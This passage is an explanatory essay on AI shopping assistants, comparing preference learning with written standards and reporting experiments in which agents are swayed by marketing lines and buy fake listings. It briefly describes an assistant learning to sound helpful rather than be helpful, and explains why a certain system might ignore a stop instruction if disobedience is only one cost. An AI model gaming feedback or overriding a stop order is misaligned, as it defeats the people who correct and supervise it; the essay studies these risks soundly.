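But the standards don't remove the need for a yardstick. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences, and once it knows the bed's size, it has to weigh the fit against the price. A company would also have to train the assistant to follow the standards, probably by having people rate how helpful and honest it is. The assistant could learn to sound helpful instead of being helpful, just as Kerr's insurance staff learned to avoid complaints.

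Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that human feedback already works partly as they propose, which makes their proposal less radical than it sounds. Raters usually say which answer is more helpful or less harmful, rather than which one they personally want, so their verdicts are evidence about a standard. On this reading, the method is better than its usual description suggests.

### The case for learning from preferences

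People can often tell which of two things is better without being able to say why. The women who wrote down reasons for liking a poster ended up less satisfied than those who just picked one. A system that learns from choices may therefore learn about values that its user would leave out of a written list or distort by trying to explain.

The most serious worry is that such a system will learn the wrong thing and act on it. The best reply is that it should treat choices as evidence and remain uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues build on an idea that Hadfield-Menell and others worked out in a game between a person and a robot. The robot's only aim is to satisfy the person's preferences, but it isn't told what they are. It can act, do nothing or leave the decision to her.

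Suppose a shopping assistant estimates that a quilt has a 60% chance of leaving its user $40 better off and a 40% chance of leaving her $50 worse off.

- If the assistant buys the quilt, her expected gain is 0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 = $4.
- If it does nothing, she gains nothing.
- If it asks and she answers correctly, it buys the quilt only when she would benefit, so her expected gain is 0.6 × 40 = $24.

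If she answers incorrectly with probability e, asking is worth 24 − 44e dollars, which is still better than buying without asking as long as e is less than about 45%. But an assistant that was certain she would gain $40 could only lose by asking, since she might refuse by mistake. Benavoli and colleagues prove more generally that if people sometimes make mistakes, a system will remain under their supervision only if it explicitly accounts for its uncertainty about what they want.

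This is a good argument for a cautious kind of preference learning. It answers the worry about the king-size quilt, since an assistant that was 94% sure about the discounts could still ask before spending $150. It is less help if the assistant has left out the right theory. An assistant that is uncertain only about how much she likes discounts will never ask about the size of her bed. Questions also take up her time, which she hired the assistant to save. A question that takes a dollar's worth of her attention makes sense before buying a quilt but not before buying toothpaste.

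An instruction to stop needs different treatment, because if the assistant counts disobedience as one more cost, a valuable enough task will outweigh it. Benavoli and colleagues would give the instruction absolute priority over the task. Absolute priority is more workable here than it was for health and chocolate, since most of the assistant's choices don't affect whether it obeys an order to stop, and it can still weigh the costs and benefits of those choices.

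### AI agents that shop

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can work well for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents make these trade-offs well, or whether a seller can sway them with labels.

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had agents running on 17 models look at two product pages in an online shop and put one product in the basket. They added a line of text to one of the pages or to neither. The lines included "Buy 1 Get 1 Free", an offer that expired within the hour, and a claim that the product was a best seller. Over more than 80,000 trials, the agents reacted strongly to these lines and to prices, ratings and the order of the pages. When 30 people made the same kind of choice 50 times each, the added lines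 changed their chance of choosing a product by 9.9 percentage points, while some of the effects on agents exceeded 90 points.

These results don't show that the agents chose badly. In the main trials, the agents knew nothing about what the shopper wanted, so a best-seller claim may have been one of the few useful pieces of information they had. "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" also saves money for someone who wants two. But a swing of 90 points means that little else about the product could have affected the choice.

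Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the monetary value of such lines. They showed a model two matching products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. If $100 headphones with the sentence "Recommended by audio experts" were chosen half the time at $110, the sentence would be worth 10% of the price. Huang had priced her students' dislike of mark-ups in a similar way.

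Buecheler and colleagues ran 113,472 trials with seven models, on headphones and coffee machines. At equal prices, six of the sentences or framings each won at least 95% of the time, but the price premiums the models accepted for them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Some only reworded a fact. One of the largest premiums was for "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". Both sentences give the buyer the same information, so a shopper whose agent paid extra for the first would get nothing for the extra money. The researchers caution that these figures depend on the prompt and the model, and do not measure the shopper's own willingness to pay.

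None of their main sentences was a discount label. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) randomly varied prices, ratings, positions and tags such as "Sponsored", but it didn't vary crossed-out prices either. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), the models clearly differed in how they responded to marketing lines such as "Flash Sale ends soon", which suggests that no single answer will hold for all of them.

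Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* reports the most direct test of a former price. Slobodan Manić, of the publication No Hacks, ran it on 14 and 15 November 2026, according to *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026). He sent nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 6,156 trips to buy Christmas presents. In about half the trips, one of the ten listings was an obvious fake, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price a fifth to a quarter of the others'. The fake scented candle, for example, cost $6, while the real ones cost $24 to $40.

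In the 2,915 purchases he reports without the fake, a listing with a crossed-out "was" price won once. The listing with the best rating, 4.9 stars, won 78% of the time, a genuinely lower price 16%, and a full refund 4%. The label that misled Thaler's friend seems to have barely influenced the models' choices, but it was competing with listings that had real advantages. To find out whether a former price affects those choices at all, an experimenter would have to add it to one of two otherwise identical products, as Buecheler and colleagues did with their sentences.

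The fake deal did much better, and how often the models bought it depended on what Manić asked for.

| Request or position | Share of purchases that were the fake |
|---|---|
| No stated preference | 19% |
| The very best | 40% |
| The best value | 53% |
| Fake listed first | 65% |
| Fake listed anywhere else | 34% |

Across all the trips that included the fake, the models bought it 37% of the time. Claude Opus never bought it in 360 attempts, while Gemini 4 Argon bought it 16% of the time and Claude Haiku 60%.

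Asking for the best value made things worse because the fake listing looked excellent on quality and price, the two things that "value" suggests. The seller could easily make up a rating, so a model that judged value by rating and price chose the listing with the least believable numbers.

On price alone, buying the fake could be a sensible gamble. If a candle is worth $35 to the shopper and an honest shop charges $30, buying it there leaves her $5 better off. The $6 candle is the better bet if the chance that it will arrive and be as good is more than about 31% (0.31 × 35 − 6 ≈ 5). It is a bad purchase mostly because of risks the request left out, such as having no present on Christmas morning or giving card details to a thief.

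The models wrote 315 times that a deal looked suspicious, but bought the fake in 137 of those cases. They could have asked questions, but did so only ten times, always about the size of some slippers. An assistant that followed Benavoli and colleagues' reasoning would have mentioned the price. The 37% is not an estimate of how often real shoppers get cheated, because the shops were invented and Manić ran the models outside the companies' own apps, which may have further safeguards.

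### Writing better instructions

A more precise instruction sometimes helps. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University had eight models choose between coffees in a simulation where they had to request each piece of information separately. Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* gives the average share of sessions in which the models chose the coffee with the lowest price by weight.

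| Instruction | Looking is free | Each look costs $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | 89% | 29% |
| Lowest price per weight | 94% | 83% |

When looking cost money, models given the vague instruction often didn't check how much coffee was in the packet. This may have been reasonable, because if the shopper had to pay $10 a look, checking the weight could easily have cost more than it saved. In that case, the models that followed the specific instruction would have served her worse. The simulation measures whether models found the lowest unit price, which is itself a proxy for getting her a good deal. The working paper has not been peer reviewed.

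The specific instruction worked well because it named a quantity that the models could look up and that the simulated sellers did not falsify. "Best value" did badly in Manić's test because it led the models to rely on numbers that a dishonest seller could invent. So a shopper should say what she needs as precisely as she can, and avoid basing the choice on a figure that the seller controls. Thaler's friend might write: "Find a warm quilt that fits a double bed, for up to $160. Ignore former prices. Ask me first if one costs less than half of what other shops charge."

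She will still have left something out, perhaps her allergy to feathers. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that the danger comes less from writing values down than from no longer revising what was written. Spizzirri thinks a fixed specification is often good enough for a limited tool that people supervise, but not for an agent that acts on its own in situations its designers didn't foresee. A quilt-buying assistant is a limited tool, and if it buys a feather quilt, its owner can return the quilt and add a line to her instructions. If she lets it do all her shopping for a year without checking, she may never find out what her instructions left out.
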